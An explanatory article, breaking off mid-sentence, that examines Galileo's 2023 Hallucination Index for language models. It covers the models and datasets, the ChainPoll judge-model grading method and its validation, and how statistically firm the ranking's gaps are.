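# The 2023 Galileo Hallucination Index: how it ranked language models and how far the ranking can be trusted

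## What the Index tested: the models, tasks and datasets

The Hallucination Index ranks large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by how often they state things that are false or unsupported. It was published on 15 November 2023 by Galileo, a San Francisco company that sells software other companies use to test and monitor the language models in their products. Galileo tested 11 models on three kinds of task, using questions from seven existing datasets. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, announced in April 2026 that it intended to buy Galileo, and *Inside Cisco's AI Pivot* (Narcisi, 2026) counts the deal among Cisco's acquisitions of that year.

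Companies choosing a model in 2023 could already consult benchmarks such as Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. *Introducing the Hallucination Index*, by Galileo's three founders, Sheth, Sanyal and Chatterji, names both and criticises existing benchmarks for three gaps. They gave a general picture of a model but did not measure the quality of the text it produced. They took no account of the kind of task, though a model that chats well may summarise badly. They also ignored how a model behaves when its prompt includes documents to work from, which is how many companies use one. Galileo's *LLM Hallucination Index*, the page that carries the ranking, adds that no benchmark report had yet measured hallucination comprehensively. That claim depends on the word "comprehensively", because TruthfulQA, one of the Index's seven datasets, had been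 used to test for false answers since 2021. The Index was new in testing the same models on tasks with and without documents.

The founders wanted to give companies a way to weigh cost against performance, and a starting point that nobody should treat "as gospel". They also hoped readers would adopt the Index's two metrics, Correctness and Context Adherence. Galileo has a commercial interest in their adoption too, because both metrics are features of its console, as Friel and Sanyal note in *ChainPoll* (2023), the Galileo paper that describes the method behind them.

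### Hallucination, with and without documents

A hallucination is output that reads plausibly but is false or is not supported by the text in the prompt. The founders trace hallucinations to a model's limited capacity to memorise what it has read, errors in its training data and out-of-date data. Friel and Sanyal distinguish two types, open-domain and closed-domain. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) includes a question about which country the Battle of El Alamein took place in. The answer is Egypt. A model that answers "Libya" from memory has produced an open-domain hallucination, which is a false claim about the world. If the prompt instead tells the model to answer from a passage about the battle that never mentions a country, "Egypt" is a closed-domain hallucination, because the passage does not support it, even though it is correct.

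Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to reduce the errors that language models make when they answer from memory. If the question is where El Alamein is, a search program finds a passage in a collection of documents that places it in Egypt and adds that passage to the prompt. The model can then use the passage to answer. The answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong passage or the model misreads the right one.

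### The models

Galileo chose its models by looking through popular model repositories, leaderboards and industry surveys. Galileo (2023) gives the exact versions in the Index's GitHub repository:

| Maker | Models | Parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | undisclosed | proprietary |
| Meta | Llama-2-70b-chat, Llama-2-13b-chat, Llama-2-7b-chat | 70, 13 and 7 billion | open |
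| TII (United Arab Emirates) | Falcon-40b-instruct | 40 billion | open |
| Mosaic ML | MPT-7b-instruct | 7 billion | open |
| Mistral | Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 7 billion | open |
| Hugging Face | Zephyr-7b-beta | 7 billion | open |

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open model, while a proprietary model stays on its maker's servers and customers pay to send it prompts. The four digits in OpenAI's model names are a month and day, so GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 is the version of 6 November 2023, released nine days before the Index.

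The eleven models came from only six families. Three of the OpenAI models are versions of GPT-3.5, three of the open models are different sizes of Llama 2, and Zephyr is Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model with further training by Hugging Face.

All four proprietary models came from OpenAI. The Index included no models from Anthropic or Google, although both companies were selling access to language models by then. Its comparison of proprietary and open models therefore covered only OpenAI's models on the proprietary side, and its top-ranked model was not tested against those of OpenAI's main commercial rivals. AIwire's *Galileo Releases New Hallucination Index Revealing Growing Intensity in LLM Arms Race* (2024) announced a new edition eight months later, with 22 models, including Anthropic's and Google's.

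### Three tasks, seven datasets

The first task was question answering without RAG, in which a model must rely on what it learned in training. Galileo took the questions from two datasets. The trickier one, TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), has 817 questions in 38 categories, each meant to draw out a falsehood that people commonly repeat. Examples include what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot or smash a mirror. To do well, a model must avoid repeating falsehoods it read in training. Lin, Hilton and Evans tried a first batch of questions on GPT-3, removed those it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more.

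TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as a truthful answer, so Lin and colleagues also measured how informative the answers were, to catch models that decline every question. Galileo's ranking has no such second measure. The correct answers to some TruthfulQA questions also change over time. For example, one that Galileo prints as a sample asks how many years ago an artificial intelligence first beat a professional at Go.

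TriviaQA, the other source for this task, tests recall. Joshi and colleagues collected about 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question is which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign (*The Guns of Navarone*). They supplied about six documents with each question to test reading comprehension, but later researchers often left the documents out to test what a model could answer without them. Friel and Sanyal also left them out in their paper, as did the Index.

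For the second task, question answering with RAG, Galileo drew on four datasets:

- NarrativeQA asks about the plots of books and films. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, had people write 46,765 questions from plot summaries, for instance how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II* (he is her son).
- DROP asks for small feats of arithmetic, counting or sorting over a paragraph. In an example from Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, a painting sells for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the question is by how much it beat the estimate.
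- MS MARCO pairs queries that people typed into a search engine with passages from the web, and asks for an answer based on the passages.
- HotpotQA asks questions about Wikipedia articles that no single article settles, so that a model has to combine facts from several.

The four datasets do not test quite the same thing. On DROP, a model can copy two prices correctly but subtract them wrongly, and give an answer that the paragraph contradicts. Friel and Sanyal say this tests a distinct and more challenging notion of consistency with a document. Such an error also differs quite a bit from what most people mean by making things up.

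NarrativeQA is the odd choice, because Friel and Sanyal had considered it for their own tests and rejected it, in a paper dated 31 October 2023, about two weeks before the Index came out. When they had GPT-4 check answers against the plot summaries, it marked 8% of ChatGPT's answers as hallucinated and 12% of the dataset's own reference answers. They concluded that many questions were ill-posed, because the summary did not contain the answer, and that ChatGPT almost never hallucinated on the rest. The dataset's own annotators had judged only 2.3% of the questions unanswerable. Friel and Sanyal wanted material for comparing hallucination detectors, so they needed a dataset on which a strong model hallucinates often. A dataset too easy for ChatGPT may still separate a middling model from a poor one, but it is much less likely to separate GPT-4 from GPT-3.5. Sanyal co-wrote both the paper and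 the Index's launch post, and so already knew of the dataset's faults.

In this second task, Galileo gave each model the relevant text and did no searching of its own, despite what the task's name suggests. Sheth and colleagues explain that they used datasets that "come with verified context". Friel and Sanyal had earlier included the search step. For a dataset of questions about Covid-19, they built a searchable store of 250,000 passages and gave the model the four closest matches for each question, whether or not they were good. The Index tested only whether a model's answers were faithful to the text provided, so a company couldn't use the ranking to find out whether its search program returns the wrong pages.

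The Index also cannot show how much documents help a model answer questions, although Galileo criticized other benchmarks for neglecting them. Measuring this would require asking the same model the same questions with and without the documents, then grading both sets of answers in the same way. Galileo used different questions and metrics for the two tasks. It graded answers given without documents on Correctness, which concerns open-domain hallucination, and answers given with documents on Context Adherence, which concerns closed-domain hallucination. A model's scores on the two tasks therefore can't be compared.

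The third task was long-form text generation, which Galileo describes as writing reports, articles, essays and stories. Galileo graded it on Correctness. All the prompts came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote to train a chatbot. Friel and Sanyal used only the opening message of each conversation, and liked the collection because its prompts resemble what people ask in practice. The prompts cover a wide range of subjects, but they are requests to a chatbot, so the task is closer to a test of long chat answers than of report writing.

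### From a question to a score

Before testing the models, the Galileo team sampled each dataset and annotated the samples to establish the right answers, according to VentureBeat. One TruthfulQA question, which Galileo shows with several models' answers, is "Where did fortune cookies originate?" Galileo says the tests covered more than 20,000 rows of text but does not define a row. If a row is one model's answer to one question, each model answered about 1,800 questions, or roughly 260 per dataset if they were split evenly.

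Galileo then turned each question into a prompt in the format that the particular model expects. According to its methodology, the question-answering prompts were zero-shot, meaning that they contained no worked examples, and they did not ask the model to reason step by step before answering. In the task with documents, Galileo added the passages as a bulleted list. Galileo treated every model alike by leaving out reasoning instructions, but this probably made DROP harder, since models do arithmetic more reliably when they write out the working.

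Galileo says it also used the same text-generation settings for every model. On a question about the origin of fortune cookies, GPT-4 answered "Japan", GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct answered "China", and Falcon-40b-instruct wrote a sentence saying they were invented in San Francisco in the early 20th century. ChainPoll, Galileo's method of asking another language model several times whether an answer contains a hallucination, gave these answers scores of 0.93, 0.52 and 0.18 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The ordering is a little surprising, because China is the popular misconception and San Francisco has a serious claim to the modern cookie.

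Galileo states that it generated the answers on a TGI server, a Hugging Face program for running language models, with "NF4 quantisation", but this cannot have applied to all 11 models. Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights. A model normally stores each weight in 16 bits, which can distinguish 65,536 values. NF4 uses 4 bits, which can distinguish 16, and it spaces those 16 levels most closely around zero, where most weights lie. This shrinks the weights of Llama-2-70b from about 140 gigabytes to about 35. Compressing a model requires access to its weights, which OpenAI does not release for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The Index therefore compared OpenAI's models, as OpenAI serves them, with compressed copies of the other seven, and any accuracy lost to rounding lowered only the open models' scores.

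Galileo combined the scores in two steps. It averaged the scores of a model's answers within each dataset, and then averaged the results across the datasets of a task. For a task with k datasets,

task score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ) / k

where m₁ is the model's mean score on the first dataset, m₂ its mean on the second, and so on. The number of questions in a dataset does not enter into the second step, so every dataset counts equally whatever its size.

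In a hypothetical example, a model has a mean score of 0.60 on 800 questions from dataset A and 0.90 on 200 questions from dataset B. Its task score is (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75. If Galileo had pooled all 1,000 answers, the mean would have been (800 × 0.60 + 200 × 0.90) / 1,000 = 0.66. Under Galileo's rule, each answer from B counts four times as much as an answer from A.

The rule is sensible because it keeps one large dataset from outweighing the others. It also determines how much each dataset affects a task score. OpenAssistant determines the whole long-form score, and TruthfulQA half of the score for answering from memory. NarrativeQA, with its ill-posed questions, makes up a quarter of the score for answering from documents, so a shift of 0.04 in a model's mean on that dataset moves its task score by 0.01.

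## How a language model graded the answers

At a minute each, 20,000 answers would take one person about eight working weeks to grade. Galileo gave the work to a judge model, which is a language model that grades the answers of other language models. Its method, ChainPoll, has three steps, as Friel and Sanyal describe it:

1. Send an answer to the judge, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, and ask whether it contains a hallucination. The prompt tells the judge to write out its reasoning and then give a yes or no.
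2. Repeat the same request, typically five times in all. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the reasoning and the verdict can change from one run to the next.
3. Divide the number of yes verdicts by the number of runs.

Correctness and Context Adherence both use this procedure, but with different prompts. For Correctness, the judge looks for false claims about the world, using only what it learned in training. For Context Adherence, the prompt includes the documents, and the judge checks whether they support the answer.

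Suppose a model answers "Libya" to the question about El Alamein, and four of the judge's five verdicts are yes. The ChainPoll score is 4/5 = 0.8, where a high number means a suspect answer. The Index reverses the scale so that 1 is good, so this answer's Correctness is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Galileo's product documentation for ChainPoll uses the same scale as the Index but reverses the question instead of the score. If two out of three runs find that the documents support an answer, the answer scores 0.667.

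The scores that Galileo published for its sample answers do not fit this description. Five votes can only produce 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, but the samples include 0.82, 0.94 and 0.23. Galileo probably did not just use more votes, because one sample scored 0.99, which would take at least 67 votes even with rounding. Weighting each verdict by the probability the judge gave it could produce such scores, but OpenAI did not supply those probabilities for gpt-3.5-turbo when Friel and Sanyal wrote their paper. Galileo does not give a vote count in its methodology or explain the finer scores. The Index's procedure therefore differed in some way from the paper's, so the paper's test results may not apply exactly to the Index.

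Friel and Sanyal thought GPT-4 a very good judge but too expensive for routine use. Polling gpt-3.5-turbo for several verdicts cost less than getting one from GPT-4. Galileo's documentation justifies polling on the grounds that valid reasoning always leads to the right answer, so only invalid reasoning produces varied answers. This works well for arithmetic, where there are many possible wrong answers and the votes for them scatter. The argument is weaker for yes-or-no questions, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

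Polling mostly makes the score steadier. If the judge would pass an answer in a share p of all possible runs, the expected score is p however many votes Galileo takes, and the standard deviation with n independent votes is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.7, the standard deviation of the average vote is 0.46 for one vote and 0.20 for five. But if the judge learned a falsehood in training and passes a wrong answer 95% of the time, the average settles near 0.95, and adding votes only makes the wrong score look more certain.

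### The RealHall test

To find out how well ChainPoll works, Friel and Sanyal assembled RealHall, a set of four datasets with a label on each answer saying whether it contains a hallucination. They compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. A tie counts as half:

AUROC = P(h > s) + ½ P(h = s)

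where h is the score of the hallucinated answer and s the score of the sound one. If two hallucinated answers score 0.8 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.4 and 0, there are four pairs to compare. Three are in the right order and one is a tie, so the AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

| Dataset | Type of hallucination | ChainPoll | ChainPoll, ordinary reasoning prompt | SelfCheck-BertScore |
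|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | open-domain | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.784 |
| DROP | closed-domain | 0.794 | 0.537 | 0.665 |
| COVID-QA | closed-domain | 0.785 | 0.707 | 0.686 |
| OpenAssistant | open-domain | 0.697 | 0.629 | 0.555 |
| Mean | | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.673 |

ChainPoll beat every other method on all four datasets. The next best method overall, SelfCheck-BertScore, has the answering model produce 20 more answers to the same question and measures how well they agree with the original. ChainPoll's lead came from the wording of its prompt. With an ordinary instruction to reason step by step, it averages 0.673, the same as SelfCheck-BertScore, and does little better than guessing on DROP. Friel and Sanyal call their better prompt "detailed CoT" (for chain of thought) but do not print it, so other researchers cannot repeat the test from the paper alone.

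ChainPoll did worst on OpenAssistant, the only dataset the Index used to rank models on long texts. Its AUROC there was 0.697, which means it put a hallucinated answer and a sound one in the wrong order about three times in ten. Long answers are probably harder to grade because they make many claims, any of which may be false.

Only three of the Index's seven datasets are in RealHall: TriviaQA, DROP and OpenAssistant. Friel and Sanyal give no AUROC for TruthfulQA, MS MARCO, HotpotQA or NarrativeQA. They had rejected NarrativeQA as noisy and too easy, yet Galileo used it in the Index two weeks later. Its faulty reference answers do no direct harm there, since ChainPoll doesn't use reference answers, but its ill-posed questions matter more. According to Galileo's documentation, a refusal passes Context Adherence if the documents lack the answer, so a model should score well for admitting this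 but not for guessing. Such questions test whether a model admits that the answer is missing, which is useful to know but narrower than reading comprehension.

#### Whose answers, and whose labels

gpt-3.5-turbo wrote nearly all the answers in RealHall. The exception was an early set of experiments on OpenAssistant, for which Friel and Sanyal also tried an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The test therefore mostly measured how well gpt-3.5-turbo finds its own mistakes. In the Index it had to grade GPT-4, a stronger model, and MPT-7b-instruct, a much weaker one. Friel and Sanyal themselves observe that weak models hallucinate in extreme ways that are easy to detect, which suggests that the judge would miss more of GPT-4's errors than of MPT's.

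A detector's AUROC can change a lot with the model whose answers it checks. SelfCheck-BertScore reached 0.784 on TriviaQA in RealHall. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a comparison of detectors, reports 0.642 for a BERT-based version of SelfCheck on TriviaQA answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Differences in how the researchers set up the method may explain some of the gap.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If a judge halved every score, its AUROC would stay the same, but every model's mean score would fall by half. The Index ranks models by their mean scores, so the judge must be equally strict with all of them, including OpenAI's, and a test on one model's answers cannot establish that it is.

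Another weakness is that GPT-4 alone labelled the answers for COVID-QA and TriviaQA. For DROP, Friel and Sanyal used a rule that counts an answer as sound if it shares any words with the reference answer. People labelled OpenAssistant answers in the earliest experiments, and Friel and Sanyal report, without giving figures, that GPT-4 disagreed with those people no more often than they disagreed with one another.

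If that is right, GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for a person on average, but a poor one for mistakes that OpenAI's models share. When GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo have learned the same falsehood, GPT-4 labels the answer as sound, gpt-3.5-turbo passes it, and the test counts this as a success. ChainPoll's best result came on a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, and its worst on the one where people did at least some of the labelling, though the length of the OpenAssistant answers may explain that just as well.

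### Human checks and the 87% claim

Galileo cited human evaluation as well as RealHall. In the Index's launch post, Sheth and colleagues call human evaluation the most trusted way of detecting hallucinations, and write that detection is "not something you can just ask another GPT to do for you". GPT-3.5 graded the Index, but their point is that people had checked its grading. They report "thousands of human evaluations" across all the datasets in the Index. The company's announcement, carried by AIwire as *Galileo Unveils Hallucination Index for LLMs, Promising Enhanced Accuracy and Reliability* (2023), adds that the metrics detected hallucinations with 87% accuracy.

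Human checks on all seven datasets would fill the largest gaps in RealHall, but neither Sheth and colleagues nor the announcement reports how many annotators there were, how often they agreed, how many answers they checked for each model, or the results for each dataset. The front page of the GitHub repository, Galileo's *Hallucination Index* (2023), describes the project and lists the models but has no scores or human labels for individual answers.

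The 87% accuracy figure is hard to interpret without such details. ChainPoll scores each answer by its share of votes, and the announcement does not give the score below which an answer counts as hallucinated. Accuracy also depends on how common hallucinations are. In *Luna*, a later Galileo paper, Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-turbo to label answers by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and found hallucinations in 5% to 22% of them, depending on the subject. A detector that labelled every answer as free of hallucinations would have been 78% to 95% accurate on those subjects.

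Galileo also states in its methodology that ChainPoll is better than asking GPT-4. But its own *RAG Quality Metrics using ChainPoll* treats GPT-4's verdicts as the standard to aim for, and claims only that ChainPoll closes much of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The AUROC figures on Galileo's site today may differ from those in the paper. In April 2024 the table in Galileo's *Hallucination Index* still matched the paper, with ChainPoll at 0.78 and random guessing at 0.50. By January 2025 Galileo had replaced the table on the 2023 ranking's page with one that lists "ChainPoll-GPT-4o" at 0.86 and random guessing at 0.60.

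OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so it cannot have graded the 2023 answers. The figure may have come from work on the next edition. *Models Ranked for Hallucinations* reports that Galileo used GPT-4o as the judge for that edition. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 by definition, so the new table has either an error or the wrong heading. All its other rows went up too. One of them, pseudo-entropy, rose from 0.55 to 0.77 and moved from fifth place to second. A change of judge would not explain this rise, because pseudo-entropy uses no judge. Friel and Sanyal computed it from how uncertain an older OpenAI model, text-curie-001, was about the words of each answer. The figure to use for the 2023 Index is 0.78.

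### Three sample questions

Galileo printed three TruthfulQA questions with three models' answers to each, under the title "Hallucination Blooper Reel". TruthfulQA comes with lists of true and false answers, so it is possible to check the judge's work on two of them against the copy of the dataset at Hugging Face:

| Question | Model | Answer | Correctness | TruthfulQA's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
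| Who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star"? | GPT-4 | Mozart | 0.99 | false |
| | GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Joseph Haydn | 0.42 | not listed |
| | Falcon-40b-instruct | Jane Taylor | 0.22 | false |
| Where did fortune cookies originate? | GPT-4 | Japan | 0.93 | false |
| | GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | China | 0.52 | false |
| | Falcon-40b-instruct | San Francisco | 0.18 | true |

The score of 0.99 for "Mozart" is a mistake. The tune is a French folk song with no recorded composer, on which Mozart wrote a famous set of variations. People often credit him with the tune itself, and the judge made the same error as the model it was grading. Nearly all of the judge's answers agreed, so polling it more times would not have helped.

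The fortune cookie question is harder to assess because the answer key may be wrong. A judge in a 1983 court battle ruled that the modern cookie originated in San Francisco, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Cracking Open the History of Fortune Cookies* reports that the cookies most likely came from Japan. The researcher Yasuko Nakamachi traced them to family bakeries near a shrine in Kyoto and found an 1878 print of a man making similar crackers. On that evidence, 0.93 for "Japan" is fair, and 0.18 for San Francisco is too low for an answer that a court and the key both support.

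The remaining question was how many years ago an artificial intelligence first beat a professional at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo did so in October 2015, eight years before the Index. GPT-4 answered "5 years ago" and scored 0.82, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct gave a date, "2016", instead of a number of years and scored 0.94. Both answers would have looked roughly right in 2021, when the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo ended, so the judge probably graded them as if it were still 2021.

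Galileo chose these examples to entertain, and three questions out of 817 are too few to show how often the judge is wrong. But the judge can evidently be confidently wrong about common misconceptions. The dataset is made up of such misconceptions, and it supplies half the score for answering from memory.

### Tests against human labels

Galileo itself later published the most relevant test of ChainPoll against human judgement. Belyi and colleagues ran ChainPoll, with gpt-3.5-turbo as judge, on RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 document-based answers in which experts had marked the hallucinations. The answers came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the three sizes of Llama 2, according to *LUMINA* (2025), so the models closely resemble those in the Index.

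On RAGTruth's question-answering task, ChainPoll caught 51% of the hallucinated answers (its recall), and 34% of the answers it flagged were really hallucinated (its precision). In other words, it missed about half the bad answers, and two out of three of its alarms were false. F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, gives these results:

| Detector | F1, question answering | F1, all three tasks |
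|---|---|---|
| ChainPoll with GPT-3.5-turbo | 40.5 | 46.7 |
| One plain prompt to GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.8 | 52.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-3.5-turbo | 43.7 | 58.8 |
| One plain prompt to GPT-4-turbo | 45.6 | 63.4 |

ChainPoll did better than a single plain prompt to the same judge in question answering, the task that matters for the Index, but not overall. SelfCheckGPT, the family of methods that ChainPoll had beaten on RealHall, scored higher than ChainPoll both in question answering and overall, even though Belyi and colleagues had chosen ChainPoll's cut-off to give it the best overall F1. On a second test, which used GPT-4-turbo's labels instead of human ones, ChainPoll had an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.66 for the plain prompt. It scored 0.75 on the general-knowledge part, which includes questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO, two of the datasets missing from RealHall.

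A detector this unreliable can still produce a usable ranking if its errors affect every model about equally, because false alarms and missed hallucinations partly cancel in an average over hundreds of answers. But it doesn't justify much confidence in a single answer's score or in a small difference between two averages.

Two papers from 2025 give independent but less direct evidence on automatic detectors. Neither tested ChainPoll, and both involve researchers at Vectara, which runs a rival hallucination leaderboard. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had 11 annotators mark hallucinations in 750 summaries, written by ten models from 75 passages. They measured each detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hallucinated texts and on sound ones. A detector that passes every text scores only 50%.

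The best detector, RAGAS with GPT-4o as judge, reached 62%, and most were close to 50%. These figures are low partly because Bao and colleagues kept passages on which popular detectors disagreed and left out the easy cases. The figures also cover only summarising, which is not one of the Index's tasks.

Two of their findings still bear on ChainPoll. All four OpenAI judges did worse with a prompt that asked for reasoning than with a simple one; GPT-4o fell from 56% to 52%. Friel and Sanyal had found that careful reasoning instructions made their judge much better, so the benefit seems to depend on the prompt and the task. The second finding is that annotators working independently sometimes agreed no better than chance, and agreement rose only after they discussed their differences. Galileo's "thousands of human evaluations" would be much more informative if Galileo also reported how well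 the evaluators agreed.

Detectors do better on less selective material. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested a range of detectors on four datasets of summaries. GPT-4o with a reasoning prompt reached 85% balanced accuracy on the RAGTruth summaries, compared with 62.5% on FaithBench. No detector averaged more than 78% across the four datasets.

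Tamber and colleagues then gave the judge other summaries of the same article, in which people had marked the hallucinations. These examples raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini on FaithBench from 69% to 84%. Voting helped less, as a majority vote of three different models reached 81%, about one point above the best of the three. Providing the examples requires people to annotate several summaries of every article in the test, and Galileo's published method does not give the judge any.

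## Which models came out ahead, and how firm the gaps are

GPT-4 came first in all three tasks, but it led by only 0.01 in two of them. Galileo showed the full results as bar charts on its site. The table gives the scores from Galileo's announcement, which AIwire carried, or from VentureBeat's report. A dash marks a score that appears in neither.

| Model | From memory (Correctness) | With documents (Context Adherence) | Long texts (Correctness) |
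|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 0.70 | – | – |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.52 | – | – |
| Zephyr-7b-beta | – | 0.71 | – |
| Falcon-40b-instruct | – | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| MPT-7b-instruct | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Neither source gives a score for Llama-2-13b or Mistral-7b. VentureBeat reports that the four models without a score all did worse than Llama-2-70b when answering from memory. Synthedia's newsletter article *Galileo's Hallucination Index and Performance Metrics Aim for Better LLM Evaluation* reports that Mistral-7b came close to OpenAI's models on long texts.

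### What Galileo recommended

Galileo recommended a different model for each task because it weighed cost as well as score. It chose GPT-4 for answering from memory, GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 for answering from documents, and Llama-2-70b, an open model, for long texts. The last two each scored 0.01 less than GPT-4 on their tasks, but GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 was cheaper and faster.

It also named two cheaper substitutes, Llama-2-13b for long texts and Zephyr for answering from documents. The announcement gives no prices to support its claim that Zephyr costs ten times less to run than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The saving would depend on how a company used the model. OpenAI charges for the text it processes, whereas a company that runs Zephyr on its own hardware pays for that hardware even when it is idle.

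Vikram Chatterji, Galileo's chief executive, told Synthedia that customers did not have to choose the model with the highest score and should "balance that with cost". That is good advice where the scores are nearly equal. He also called Llama-2-70b "very good" for question answering. The Index supports that less well, because the model scored 0.12 below GPT-4 without documents and 0.08 below it with them. On its methodology page, Galileo suggests using the ranking only to pick three candidates, then testing them on the customer's own data.

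### Scores from different tasks

GPT-4 scored 0.77 from memory and 0.76 with documents. The two tasks used different questions and metrics, so the lower score is not evidence that documents made it worse.

Llama-2-70b scored 0.65 on the first task and 0.82 on the third, but this does not show that it is more truthful when it writes at length. The two tasks use the same metric but different questions, and TruthfulQA's trick questions count only in the first.

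Comparing the spread of scores is tempting too. In a post titled *LLM Hallucination Index*, Kore.ai, which sells software for building chatbots, calls RAG an "equaliser" because models differ less when they have documents. The published scores do run from 0.40 to 0.77 from memory, and only from 0.58 to 0.76 with documents. Kore.ai may be right, since a model that can look up an answer does not need to have memorised it. But an unreliable judge also narrows the spread. If the judge catches a share c of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags a share f of sound ones, then

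measured gap = true gap × (c − f)

A judge that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers shrinks a true gap of 0.30 to 0.21, and one that catches 60% and wrongly flags 20% shrinks it to 0.12. Galileo did not publish these rates for either task, so the narrower spread could come from the documents, the questions or the judge.

### How much of a gap could be chance

Galileo published no margins of error. Readers can estimate them roughly from the number of answers, but the estimates are only illustrative because Galileo does not say what it means by "20k+ rows".

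Suppose first that a row is one graded answer, so that each model gave about 260 answers per dataset. A single answer's score lies between 0 and 1, so if a model's mean score is a, the variance of its scores is at most a(1 − a). It reaches that limit when every answer scores either 0 or 1. For two models with task scores a and b, the standard error of the difference is then at most

√[(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (n × k)]

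where n is the number of answers per dataset and k the number of datasets in the task. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that the luck of the draw in questions would produce between two equally good models. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 from memory, it is √[(0.177 + 0.192) / (260 × 2)] = 0.027.

| Task | Comparison | Gap | Standard error (at most) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
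| From memory | GPT-4 over GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 0.03 | 0.027 | 1.1 |
| From memory | GPT-4 over Llama-2-70b | 0.12 | 0.028 | 4.3 |
| From memory | GPT-4 over MPT-7b | 0.37 | 0.028 | 13 |
| With documents | GPT-4 over GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.5 |
| With documents | GPT-4 over Zephyr-7b | 0.05 | 0.019 | 2.6 |
| With documents | GPT-4 over MPT-7b | 0.18 | 0.020 | 8.9 |
| Long texts | GPT-4 over Llama-2-70b | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.3 |
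| Long texts | GPT-4 over MPT-7b | 0.30 | 0.039 | 7.7 |

Statisticians usually treat a gap as real only if it is at least about two standard errors. By that rule, in all three tasks the leaders are tied and MPT-7b is clearly behind GPT-4.

If a row is instead a prompt that all 11 models answered, each dataset has about 2,860 prompts, 11 times as many as before, and the standard errors shrink by a factor of √11, or 3.3. GPT-4's lead of 0.03 from memory becomes convincing, but its leads of 0.01 remain unconvincing, at 1.8 standard errors with documents and 1.0 on long texts. The datasets can't all be the same size on this reading, because TruthfulQA has only 817 questions. If all 817 were used and the other datasets split the remaining prompts evenly, the standard error from memory would be about 0.012, and GPT-4's lead there would still be about 2.5 times as large. The first reading seems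 more likely, since VentureBeat reports that Galileo cut the datasets down by sampling.

The standard errors in the table are probably too large, because the models presumably answered the same questions. A hard question lowers several models' scores at once, and this shared variation cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the standard error of the difference between them would fall by about 30%. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 when answering from memory would then be 1.6 standard errors, still short of two. Its lead of 0.01 with documents would reach two standard errors only if the correlation were about 0.93, which is implausible for two different models. Rounding adds to the doubt, because a gap of 0.01 between rounded scores could have been anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02 before rounding.

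### An OpenAI judge for OpenAI's models

More questions would reduce the effect of luck but would not correct for a judge that overrates some models more than others. The judge in Galileo's published method is gpt-3.5-turbo, and four of the 11 models came from OpenAI. Researchers have found that many judge models score their own answers too highly (self-preference), and that some also overrate answers from the same maker's other models. In the Index, this would raise the OpenAI models' scores relative to those of the other seven.

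The study closest to the Index in its choice of models is by Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*. They had nine models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer 596 prompts and then grade all the answers, and three people rated each answer too. A judge may score its own answers highly simply because they are good, so they fitted an equation of this form:

judge's score = baseline + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a sibling model)

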